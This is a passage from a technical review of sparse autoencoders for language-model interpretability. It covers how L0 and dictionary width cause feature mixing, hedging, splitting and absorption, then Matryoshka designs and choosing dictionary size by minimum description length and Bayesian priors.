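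The experimental results differ from the theorem's prediction that any two features that occur together should mix positively. At zero correlation there was no mixing, although two independent features that are each present in 40% of inputs occur together in 16% of them. At a correlation of −0.4 the mixing was negative, although the features would still occur together in about 6% of inputs.

In a remark after the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the correlation determines the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$. That cannot be right, because event $A$ includes only inputs where both strengths are positive, so the expectation is always positive.

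A likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the trained autoencoders have but the proof leaves out. The researchers did not test this, so what follows is reasoning. The bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can supply the average amount of whatever the latents leave out. A latent then lowers the error by including $f_0$ only if $f_0$ is missing more than usual when that latent fires. If it is missing less than usual, the latent lowers the error by subtracting $f_0$.

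*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) supports this idea with a related experiment, which trained an autoencoder with one latent on two features present in 25% and 20% of inputs. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the first feature, and the decoder bias learned the second with a strength of 0.2, equal to its firing rate. When the second feature was less common in inputs that contained the first, the latent also learned a negative component of the second feature. The experiment limits the number of latents in the dictionary rather than L0, but a bias can compensate for missing features in either case.

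The five-feature model shows how this would work at an L0 of 1.8, where the autoencoder has to leave out about one active feature in ten. Assume for simplicity that every active feature has strength 1 and that the omissions are random. Then $f_0$ is present without its latent firing in 4% of inputs, and its latent doesn't fire in 64% of inputs overall, so the best bias along $f_0$ is 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.0625. The table shows how much of $f_0$ is missing on average when the latent for one of the other features fires, before training has tilted any direction.

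| Correlation with $f_0$ | Chance that $f_0$ is present | Amount its latent leaves out | Amount the bias supplies | Amount still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.0640 | 0.0265 | 0.0375 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0160 | 0.0535 | −0.0375 |

The last column has the same sign as the mixing in all three experiments. Training the same autoencoders without a bias would test the explanation directly. If it is right, independent features should then mix positively.

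The bias would help plain TopK less. In plain TopK, a latent fails to fire because too many other features are present, so features go missing mostly when other latents are firing. The bias corrects only for the average, so it can't cancel this, and even independent features should mix. With BatchTopK and a bias, features seem to mix only if they are correlated. This hardly changes the practical conclusion for language models, where few concepts are likely to be completely independent.

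### Changing L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the 50-feature model to test whether the damage from a low L0 can be corrected later in training. They started one autoencoder at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and then trained them for another 5,000 steps at 11.

The autoencoder whose L0 started too high learned the correct features, while the one whose L0 started too low still had many wrong latents at the end. The researchers suggest that the mixed dictionary is a local minimum, because training at a low L0 pushes the latents towards it. A high L0 allows wrong directions but does not push latents towards them, so training can move away from them more easily. The researchers tried one schedule in each direction, and longer training at the correct L0 might have repaired more latents. Still, the result suggests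 that if L0 changes during training, it should approach the target from above.

The post on the 20-feature model describes another way to deal with an unknown L0, which is to train one autoencoder on two reconstruction errors at once, one with an L0 of 4 and the other with an L0 of 8. When the two errors had equal weight, the latents still clearly mixed features. When the error at an L0 of 8 counted 20 times as much as the other, the autoencoder recovered all the features. The researchers could tell that 20 was a good weight only because they already knew the features.

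When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature data, L0 stayed near 11, close to the correct value, over a wide range of penalty weights. They credit the training method, which comes from Anthropic. The data may also have helped, because almost no feature has a strength between 0 and 0.5, so many thresholds separate present features from absent ones equally well.

Language model activations may not have such a gap. In the JumpReLU runs on GPT-2 Small described earlier, L0 doubled each time Bussmann and colleagues cut the penalty weight roughly in half, with no sign of a plateau. They used a different version of the training method, so the comparison isn't exact.

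### Steering with a mixed latent

Researchers also steer language models by adding a latent's direction to the activation while the model runs, hoping to make the model act as if a concept were present. Adding 10 units of the mixed latent from the two-feature example ($\alpha = 0.6$) adds about 8.3 units of $f_1$ and 5.5 units of $f_2$. A real mixed latent could contain small parts of many more features.

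Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this can produce combinations that never occur in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. Negative components may be worse, since the opposite of a feature's direction might not represent anything in the model. They suspect this helps explain why steering with sparse autoencoders has often given disappointing results, but they ran no steering experiments.

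Poor steering is weak evidence that L0 is too low, because it has other possible causes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, sparse coding tends to keep a stable surface cue, such as the word "wait", and lose the parts that vary from one piece of reasoning to another, even when the dictionary is perfect. They also tested latents that seem to respond to reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they could activate between 45% and 90% of these latents by inserting a few words into text that contained no reasoning. Their small steering test changed the model's results very little. A better test of whether L0 is too low would be to steer with latents from several autoencoders that differ only in L0.

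## What goes wrong when the dictionary is too small or too large?

In the synthetic experiments on L0, every feature had its own latent. Nobody can ensure this for a language model, because the number of features is unknown. An autoencoder with too few latents blends features that tend to occur together (feature hedging). With too many, it splits general concepts into narrow ones (feature splitting), or a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should (feature absorption). Some pairs of features cause problems at every dictionary size.

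### One latent for two features

The one-latent experiments in *Feature Hedging* show how a dictionary that is too small blends features. Chanin and colleagues used two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1 whenever it is present. Since $f_1$ is always more common, the latent should track it and ignore $f_2$, as it does when the features are independent.

Hedging starts when the features are related. In this experiment, $f_2$ was a special case of $f_1$, as "poodle" is of "dog". $f_1$ was present in 25% of inputs, and $f_2$ in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$.

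A calculation that leaves out the bias gives nearly the same figure. In this example, 20% of inputs contain $f_1$ alone and 5% contain both features. A latent that points along $f_1$ has no error on inputs with $f_1$ alone and an error of 1 on inputs with both, so the expected error is 0.05. Tilting the latent to $f_1 + 0.24f_2$ raises the error on inputs with $f_1$ alone to 0.053 but lowers the error on inputs with both to 0.553. The expected error falls to 0.2 × 0.053 + 0.05 × 0.553, or about 0.038, which is the lowest for any direction.

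A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here. Because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the correct one. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a similar pair with L1 weights of 0 and 0.1, and the minimum stayed in the same place.

The L1 penalty can help when the features are only correlated. In another experiment, $f_2$ was present in 20% of the inputs with $f_1$ and 10% of those without it. The latent mixed the two features at an L1 weight of 0.001 but learned $f_1$ alone at 0.1. A latent that contains some $f_2$ also fires when $f_2$ is present by itself, which happens in 7.5% of inputs, and a strong enough penalty on this extra firing outweighs the benefit of mixing the features. When the correlation was negative, the latent gained a negative $f_2$ component, and a stronger penalty didn't remove it because a negative component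 never makes the latent fire more often.

As a control, the researchers gave the autoencoder a second latent and trained it on the same correlated data with the weaker penalty. It recovered both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the missing latent caused the mixing in these cases. The control did not include the "poodle" and "dog" case, where a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, as explained below.

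Hedging lowers the squared error in the same way as the mixing caused by a low L0. But raising L0 can't fix hedging, because the missing feature has no latent to activate.

### Hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked at how old latents change when new ones are added. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature.

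They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the extra latents on the same tokens, so that the two differed only in the additions. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $L$ is the original number of latents and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of latent $i$'s decoder direction. $P_{\text{new}}$ projects this difference onto the space that the new latents span, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the space of 64 random directions. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new directions more than chance would explain.

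The researchers tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, and it was still above zero at 65,536. Raising L0 from about 5 to 200 affected hedging much less than changing the width did, although BatchTopK autoencoders showed somewhat more hedging when L0 was very low.

These results fit the theory, but the measure has two weaknesses. Adding 64 latents to a dictionary of 128 enlarges it by half, while adding 64 to a dictionary of 65,536 enlarges it by 0.1%, so some of the decline with width comes from how the measure is designed. The random baseline may also be too easy to exceed. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and both new latents and ordinary training noise are probably concentrated in those directions, so the hedging degree could be positive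 without any hedging.

A single example gives more direct evidence. The researchers added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and it learned to fire on references to CSS, the language used to style web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS files and other resources. The one-latent model predicts hedging between features related in this way.

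### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters within base64, another mostly on digits, and a third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more base64 latents.

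The researchers learned from the three narrower latents that the model treats different kinds of base64 differently, which they had not expected. But the larger dictionary no longer had the general latent, so finding all base64 text in it requires knowing which latents to combine.

Both parts of the training objective reward splitting. Suppose every base64 token contains a general "base64" feature of strength 1, plus either a "letter" or a "digit" feature of strength 0.5. All three features are perpendicular, and letters and digits are equally common. Three possible dictionaries are:

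| Latents | Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "base64" with an average of the two details | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| "base64 letter" and "base64 digit" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "base64", "letter" and "digit" | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A second latent removes the error without raising L0, so an autoencoder with room for it will split the concept. A third latent could represent "base64" separately, but it would double L0 without lowering the error further. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the split version even when latents are plentiful. Only a criterion that also penalises dictionary size, such as description length, discourages splitting.

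Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Google's earlier autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and whether a single combined latent would be better depends on what the user wants. The researchers detect such splits by adding latents to a classifier one at a time. If the classifier is much better with two latents than with one, the concept has probably split in two.

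### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists and seems to work. *A is for Absorption* demonstrates it on synthetic data with four features and four latents. One feature, $f_0$, was present in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When $f_1$ occurred only together with $f_0$, the latent for $f_0$ kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever $f_1$ was present. The latent for $f_1$ now pointed along $f_0 + f_1$, so it reconstructed both features. The latents for the other two features didn't change.

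This dictionary has no reconstruction error and is sparser than the correct one. The correct dictionary uses two latents on the 5% of inputs that contain both features and one on the 20% that contain $f_0$ alone, an average of 0.30 active latents for this pair. The absorbing dictionary uses one latent in both cases, for an average of 0.25. An L1 penalty also favours it, because on an input with both features the correct latents have values of 1 and 1, while the absorbing latent has a value of about 1.41.

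TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, but their limit on L0 can have the same effect. For this pair, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly at an L0 of 0.30, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. At 0.25, only the absorbing dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly. With these designs, then, an L0 that is too low encourages absorption as well as mixing, while the true L0 removes that pressure but doesn't favor the dictionary without absorption.

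The researchers looked for evidence in a real model using spelling, where the correct answer is known for every token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise a token's first letter, and looked for latents that did the same. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

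That latent also carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Zeroing it changed the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it.

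Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the width or L0 does not solve the problem. None of the latents they picked for the letters performed as well as the probes. First-letter latents in autoencoders with a low L0 tended to miss many tokens but were rarely wrong when they fired, while those in autoencoders with a high L0 tended to miss few tokens but were often wrong. Spelling is an unusual task, and these results don't show how common absorption is for concepts such as deception, where nobody has a complete list of correct answers. A latent that fails to fire could do the most harm in those cases, because someone using it to monitor a model might wrongly conclude that the concept is absent.

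Hedging and absorption differ in ways that make them hard to fix together:

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Squared error | Pressure for sparsity |
| When it happens | Related features, at least one without a latent | One feature is a special case of another, and both have latents |
| What changes | A latent's encoder and decoder, in the same way | The general latent's encoder and the specific latent's decoder |
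| Effect of more latents | Less hedging | More absorption |

For "poodle" and "dog", one latent leads to hedging and two lead to absorption. A third latent doesn't help, because the absorbing dictionary already reconstructs every dog input without error using one active latent, the fewest possible. With an ordinary sparsity penalty, no width makes the correct dictionary the best solution for such a pair.

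### The best L0 depends on the width

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested what happens when both settings vary. They reused their synthetic data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, but gave the autoencoder only 25 latents. With too few latents for every feature, the autoencoder lowers its error most by covering the 25 most common ones. On average, 7.6 of these are present per input, so the researchers expected the best L0 to be 7.6 instead of 11.

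In BatchTopK autoencoders trained with values of $k$ from 1 to 20, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6 and mixed features more at lower and higher values. Even at 7.6, the latents contained parts of the rarer features that had no latent of their own. A correct L0 therefore removes the mixing caused by a wrong L0, but not the hedging caused by the narrow dictionary.

The right L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width, and narrower dictionaries should generally have a lower one. How much lower depends on how quickly features become rare. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i$, the average number of active features is about 40% higher among the top million than among the top 16,000, so an autoencoder with a million latents needs a clearly higher L0. If the frequency is proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$, the difference is only about 0.5%, and the same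 L0 would work for both.

Google's newer suite uses the same L0 targets at every width, but comparing two widths at the same L0 is fair only if the additional features are very rare. The best L0 may also vary within one model. In the first-letter experiments, latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the later half. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, because the pattern also differed from letter to letter.

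### How many latents does a rare concept need?

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) proposes a simple model of how an autoencoder allocates its latents. Feature $i$ is present with strength 1 in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and absent from the rest. It adds $p_i$ to the loss if no latent represents it, and only the sparsity penalty, $\lambda p_i$, if one does. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to represent the $N$ most common features.

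Frequency then determines the width at which a concept gets its own latent. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$, a feature 1,000 times rarer than another has a rank number $1000^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ times as large. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the dictionary must be 100 times as wide to include the rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding on Claude 3 Sonnet, where autoencoders learned concepts roughly in order of frequency. In the model, the part of the loss that depends on width shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, which also explains why the error can fall smoothly as a dictionary grows, as the scaling laws describe.

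In this model a right size exists. It equals the number of features, and further latents save nothing. Early researchers tried to find that point from the outside. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, proposed several signs, two of which remain easy to use:

- Latents that never fire suggest that the dictionary has more latents than there are features.
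- Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes suggests that both have found real features. For each latent in one dictionary, the researchers find the most similar direction in a larger one, and then average these similarities.

Dead latents and agreement between dictionaries are sensible signs of whether the size is right on synthetic data with a fixed list of independent features, but they are less reliable for language models. Gao and colleagues found that dead latents can result from poor training. Surplus latents can also stay active by splitting concepts that already have a latent. Absorption doesn't show up in agreement, because the general latent keeps the right direction and only its firing changes. Splitting can lower the agreement between two dictionaries that are both useful.

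Bricken and colleagues thought that the exact dictionary size might matter less than it seems. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that a smaller one gives a less precise summary of them. They also observed that the features don't form a simple tree, because latents from a small dictionary can both split and merge as the dictionary grows. Hedging is a further problem for this view, because a hedged latent can contain a negative component of an unrelated feature, so it is not a summary or a broader version of a feature.

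In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents form a complete set of elementary units. Adding certain latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one, so it had been incomplete. They also trained an autoencoder on the larger one's decoder directions and found that many of the larger one's latents were combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary, and so not elementary. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task, or to look for elementary units by other means.

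### Concepts that form curves

The argument for a right size also depends on each feature needing only one latent. Some concepts vary continuously, and networks seem to represent them along curves or surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. The representations of the days of the week, for instance, form a circle in some models.

There is no obvious number of latents for representing a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point exactly if two may fire at once. If only one may fire, each latent has to cover an arc of the circle. For a circle of radius 1, the average squared error is then about 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. In this case adding latents always reduces the error, even though the circle is still a single concept.

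Michaud and colleagues saw this kind of division, called tiling, when they trained L1-penalized ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. Adding latents kept lowering the total loss slightly until the autoencoder had dozens. They worry that an autoencoder could use new latents to divide a common manifold more and more finely instead of representing rarer features that have no latents yet.

Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose that the loss on one manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, while feature frequencies fall as before, with exponent $1+\alpha$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, tiling soon stops paying, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number found grows only as

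$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation with a single, very common manifold and a $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents represented the manifold.

A simple circle is unlikely to do this. In the one-latent example above, the error falls roughly as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta$ is 2 and tiling quickly stops being worthwhile. For a $D$-dimensional surface, $\beta$ is about $2/D$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the problem would occur only on surfaces with more than four dimensions. This estimate assumes that one latent fires at a time, and a real autoencoder's rate could differ.

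Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are affected, because nobody knows either rate for a language model. In their experiments, some synthetic manifolds had room for thousands of latents, but when points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in direction, the autoencoders did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. If real manifolds vary in this way, they may not distort the dictionary much.

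Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such structures in Llama 3.1 8B and found curved arrangements for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's answers smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them. The researchers then trained five designs of autoencoder with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. These autoencoders spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents, whereas an ideal one would use a small, fixed group, with about as many latents as the dimensions the manifold occupies. Most of the autoencoders represented years with both latents for the decade and latents for a particular last digit, which fired on every tenth year.

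This is good evidence that extra latents often go to parts of a concept that already has latents. It doesn't show that the problem grows with width, since the dictionaries were only 8 or 16 times as large as the activation dimension. L0 also seems to be part of the cause. On synthetic manifolds, the same researchers found that TopK autoencoders were best at using compact groups of latents when $k$ was about 4. With a lower $k$, unrelated groups of latents shared pieces of each manifold, and with a higher $k$, many redundant latents fired for each point.

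### Training several widths at once

Since narrow dictionaries hedge and wide ones absorb, one response is to avoid choosing a single width. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest might be the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on up to the full width. During training, each of these has to reconstruct the activation without help from the later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

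$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} w_m\,\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $w_m$ is the weight of that level. Standard Matryoshka autoencoders set every weight to 1. Designs with a sparsity penalty also add that penalty at each level.

The nesting discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" comes later. If the general latent didn't fire on the word "short", the 128-latent dictionary would have nothing to represent the letter S there, and its error would rise. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on synthetic data, an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the general feature, while a Matryoshka autoencoder with the same number of latents did not.

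The benefits seem to carry over to language models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in tests on Gemma 2 2B from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, the design had much less absorption and splitting than others, with competitive reconstruction. It was also at or near the top in sparse probing, and its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

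The drawback is that the inner levels are narrow autoencoders, which hedge. Chanin and colleagues, in *Feature Hedging*, showed that changing the weights on the levels' losses can balance hedging against absorption. Absorption subtracts the specific features from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so the two effects can cancel out. They used synthetic data with one general feature and three special cases of it, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the general one. The inner level had a single latent. With a weight of zero on the inner level, the autoencoder absorbed, and when the inner level alone determined its latent, that latent hedged. With a weight of 0.25, the result was almost perfect. Training started from the correct dictionary, so the experiment shows that the balanced loss keeps the right answer, not that training would find it from a random start.

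The balance also depends on the data. When the three special cases appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the general feature, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise was about 0.17, which still left slight hedging of the most common case and slight absorption of the rarest.

Researchers trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and an L0 of 40. Each level's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger level's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than a standard Matryoshka or an ordinary autoencoder on sparse probing, splitting, and a test of whether removing a few latents damages one concept without damaging others. A related test that should measure much the same thing gave better results at higher fractions, and the researchers could not explain why.

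A trainer who uses this design still has to choose the size of the widest dictionary and the sizes and weights of the inner ones. The most useful latents may also still differ between training runs and between values of L0, as the review in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out.

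## How can counting bits choose a dictionary?

Counting bits puts reconstruction error, sparsity and dictionary size on one scale, so a trainer can weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. A trainer who looks only at reconstruction error will always want more latents, and looking only at L0 would allow a dictionary that memorises the data. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 for choosing between statistical models.

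### The shortest complete message

Suppose a sender has to transmit some data exactly, using as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model, which describes the regularities in the data, and then transmit the data in a code that exploits those regularities. This is a two-part code, and its length is

$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given the model}) .$$

The principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total code length. The best code for an outcome of probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and a certain outcome takes none.

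Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens and the sender has to transmit which ones. Listing yes or no for each token takes 1,000 bits. A simple model gives the latent one firing rate. The sender transmits the number 100, which takes about 10 bits, and then identifies which arrangement of 100 firings occurred. A richer model gives each half of the text its own rate, so the sender transmits two counts of about 9 bits each.

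| Where the latent fires | One rate | Two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times in each half | 10 + 464 = 474 bits | 18 + 461 = 479 bits |
| 90 times in the first half, 10 in the second | 10 + 464 = 474 bits | 18 + 403 = 421 bits |

The richer model shortens the second part of the message in both cases. When the firings are evenly spread, it shortens that part by 3 bits but takes 8 more bits to state, so the simple model gives the shorter total message. When the halves really differ, the richer model gives a much shorter total.

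### Coding an image patch

People who trained dictionaries on images had to choose the same two settings long before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Ramírez and Sapiro proposed choosing both by code length in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (2010) and developed the method further in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011).

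Their data were mostly patches of 8×8 pixels from greyscale images. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an uncompressed patch takes 8 bits per pixel. A dictionary $D$ has $p$ directions, which image researchers call elements or atoms. It approximates a patch $y$ as $Da$, where $a$ holds the coefficients, and leaves a residual $e = y - Da$. A receiver who has all three parts can restore the patch exactly, so the total length is

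$$L = L(e) + L(a) + L(D) .$$

Pixels are whole numbers, so the residual needs only whole-number precision. Ramírez and Sapiro treat each entry of the residual as the sum of measurement noise, whose variance they estimate from the image, and an error from the dictionary's imperfect fit. They don't know the typical size of this second error, so they average over many possible sizes, which gives a code nearly as short as if they had known the right one. Very large errors take only slightly more bits to encode than large ones, so a few odd pixels have little influence on the dictionary.

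**The coefficients.** With $k$ active elements, the sender transmits how many there are, which ones, their signs and their sizes:

$$L(a) = \log_2 p + \log_2\binom{p}{k} + k + L(\text{sizes}) .$$

If 5 of a dictionary's 250 elements are active, it takes about 8 bits to encode how many are active, 33 to encode which ones, and 5 to encode their signs. Ramírez and Sapiro round the sizes of the coefficients to multiples of 16, and with their settings a size of 64 takes about 4 bits. A sixth element with a coefficient of that size would add about 5 bits for its position, 1 for its sign and 4 for its size. The sixth element is worth using only if it shortens the residual's code by more than these 10 bits.

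This comparison sets the sparsity. The algorithm starts with no active elements, tries each element in turn, and activates the one that shortens the total most. It repeats this until no element shortens the total further. Complicated patches therefore get more elements than simple ones, without a target for L0.

**The dictionary.** The sender transmits each entry with a precision of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patches, because more data fix the dictionary more exactly. This takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per entry. (The 2010 paper charges twice as much, and the 2011 paper uses the smaller figure.)

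With 100,000 patches, a 251st element adds about 530 bits to the dictionary. It also lengthens every patch's position code, because the sender has to pick from a longer list. With 5 active elements per patch, the increase is about 0.035 bits per patch, or about 3,500 bits in all. To shorten the total, the new element has to save about 4,000 bits elsewhere in the code. If 1,000 patches use it, it has to save about 4 bits on each.

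With ten times as much data, the longer list adds ten times as many bits, while describing the element itself takes only about 100 more. On large data sets, the penalty on size therefore comes mostly from the position codes and depends on how the sender codes positions. In the 2011 paper, Ramírez and Sapiro also estimate a separate firing rate for each element from the patches already sent. Under that code, an element that never fires adds only about 9 bits over 100,000 patches, so the penalty for a rare element can differ greatly between two sensible codes.

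The 2011 code also uses fewer bits for smooth elements, because it predicts each pixel of an element from its neighbours and transmits only the difference. This method has no obvious counterpart in a language model, since the entries of an activation have no neighbours.

### Growing and pruning the dictionary

Ramírez and Sapiro tried two ways of finding the dictionary size that needs the fewest bits in total. Backward selection trains a large dictionary and then removes elements as long as the total falls. Forward selection starts with an empty dictionary and adds one element at a time, set to the main direction of the data still unexplained. It retrains the whole dictionary after each addition and stops when the total no longer falls. They also ran a faster forward version that retrains only briefly.

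On a large set of photographs, backward selection kept 250 of 256 elements and reached 4.1 bits per pixel. They then compared the methods on a single image, "Boats":

| Method | Elements | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Forward, brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary is more than eight times the size of the smallest, but its code is less than 2% shorter. It is still the best by this criterion, because the difference of 0.06 bits per pixel between the first two rows adds up to 15,000 bits on an image of 250,000 pixels. Forward selection stopped long before reaching that size, so it must have stopped at a local minimum. In practice, the search method influenced the chosen size more than the criterion did.

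The dictionaries were still useful for removing noise. Ramírez and Sapiro compared them with K-SVD, a standard dictionary method with several hand-tuned settings, on four images at two noise levels. They scored the results in decibels, where 3 more decibels mean about half the squared error. Their better variant scored between 0.6 decibels below K-SVD and 0.8 above it, and it beat earlier work based on description length by 2.2 to 4.9 decibels. However, this variant uses an error limit based on the noise level. The variant that relies on code length throughout, which they call truly parameter-free, did worse in seven of the eight cases.

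They also used code length to classify textures. They trained one dictionary per texture and assigned each patch of a mosaic to the dictionary that described it in the fewest bits. Accuracy was 77% when they judged each patch alone and 95.3%, comparable to the best methods of the time, when they averaged the code length over all patches within 20 pixels. The improvement makes sense because training minimises the average length over many patches, which only weakly constrains the length for any single patch.

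Neither task tests whether the elements are the true parts of images, and Ramírez and Sapiro don't claim that they are. They address cases where sparsity is a modelling device rather than a hypothesis about the data, and they use probability models only to build codes.

### Letting a prior set the size

Bayesian statisticians reach a similar trade-off in another way. They assign each possible dictionary a prior probability before seeing the data, then update it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, used a prior called the beta process to infer the dictionary size from images. Paisley and Carin had developed this prior for a related model, according to *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification* (2015).

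Huang, Paisley and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary Learning for Compressed Sensing MRI*, applied the same approach to medical scans. Their model generates data in four steps:

1. Draw $K$ random elements, with $K$ larger than the number anyone expects to need.
2. Give element $k$ a firing probability $\pi_k$, drawn from the distribution $\text{Beta}\big(c\gamma/K,\; c(1-\gamma/K)\big)$. Most of these probabilities are tiny and a few are large.
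3. For each patch, switch each element on or off with its probability and give the active ones random strengths.
4. Add noise.

The mean of $\pi_k$ is $\gamma/K$, so under the prior an average of $\gamma$ elements are active, however large $K$ is. A sampling algorithm then finds elements, probabilities and strengths that are likely given the patches, and the unneeded elements end up with almost no chance of firing.

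In an example with $K = 108$, the fitted model used fewer than 100 elements, many of them rarely, and used more of them for complicated patches. It also estimated the noise level as 20.4, when the true value was 20. The result scored 32.9 decibels, compared with 32.3 for K-SVD with the right noise setting and 28.9 with a wrong one. Researchers still use such models. For example, *Joint space-time wind field data extrapolation and uncertainty quantification* (2025) uses one to fill in wind measurements.

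The beta process doesn't imply a fixed correct size, though. In the limit of infinite $K$, the expected number of elements that $N$ patches use grows like $c\gamma \ln N$, so it keeps increasing with more data. The user also has to choose $c$, $\gamma$ and several other constants.

*Bayesian sparse reconstruction* (2018) proposes comparing sizes more directly by computing the evidence for each number of elements, meaning the probability of the data averaged over all the model's possible settings. A larger model spreads its probability over more possible data sets, so its evidence falls unless the extra elements improve the fit enough. This averaging is feasible for small problems but takes too much computation for a dictionary with millions of latents.

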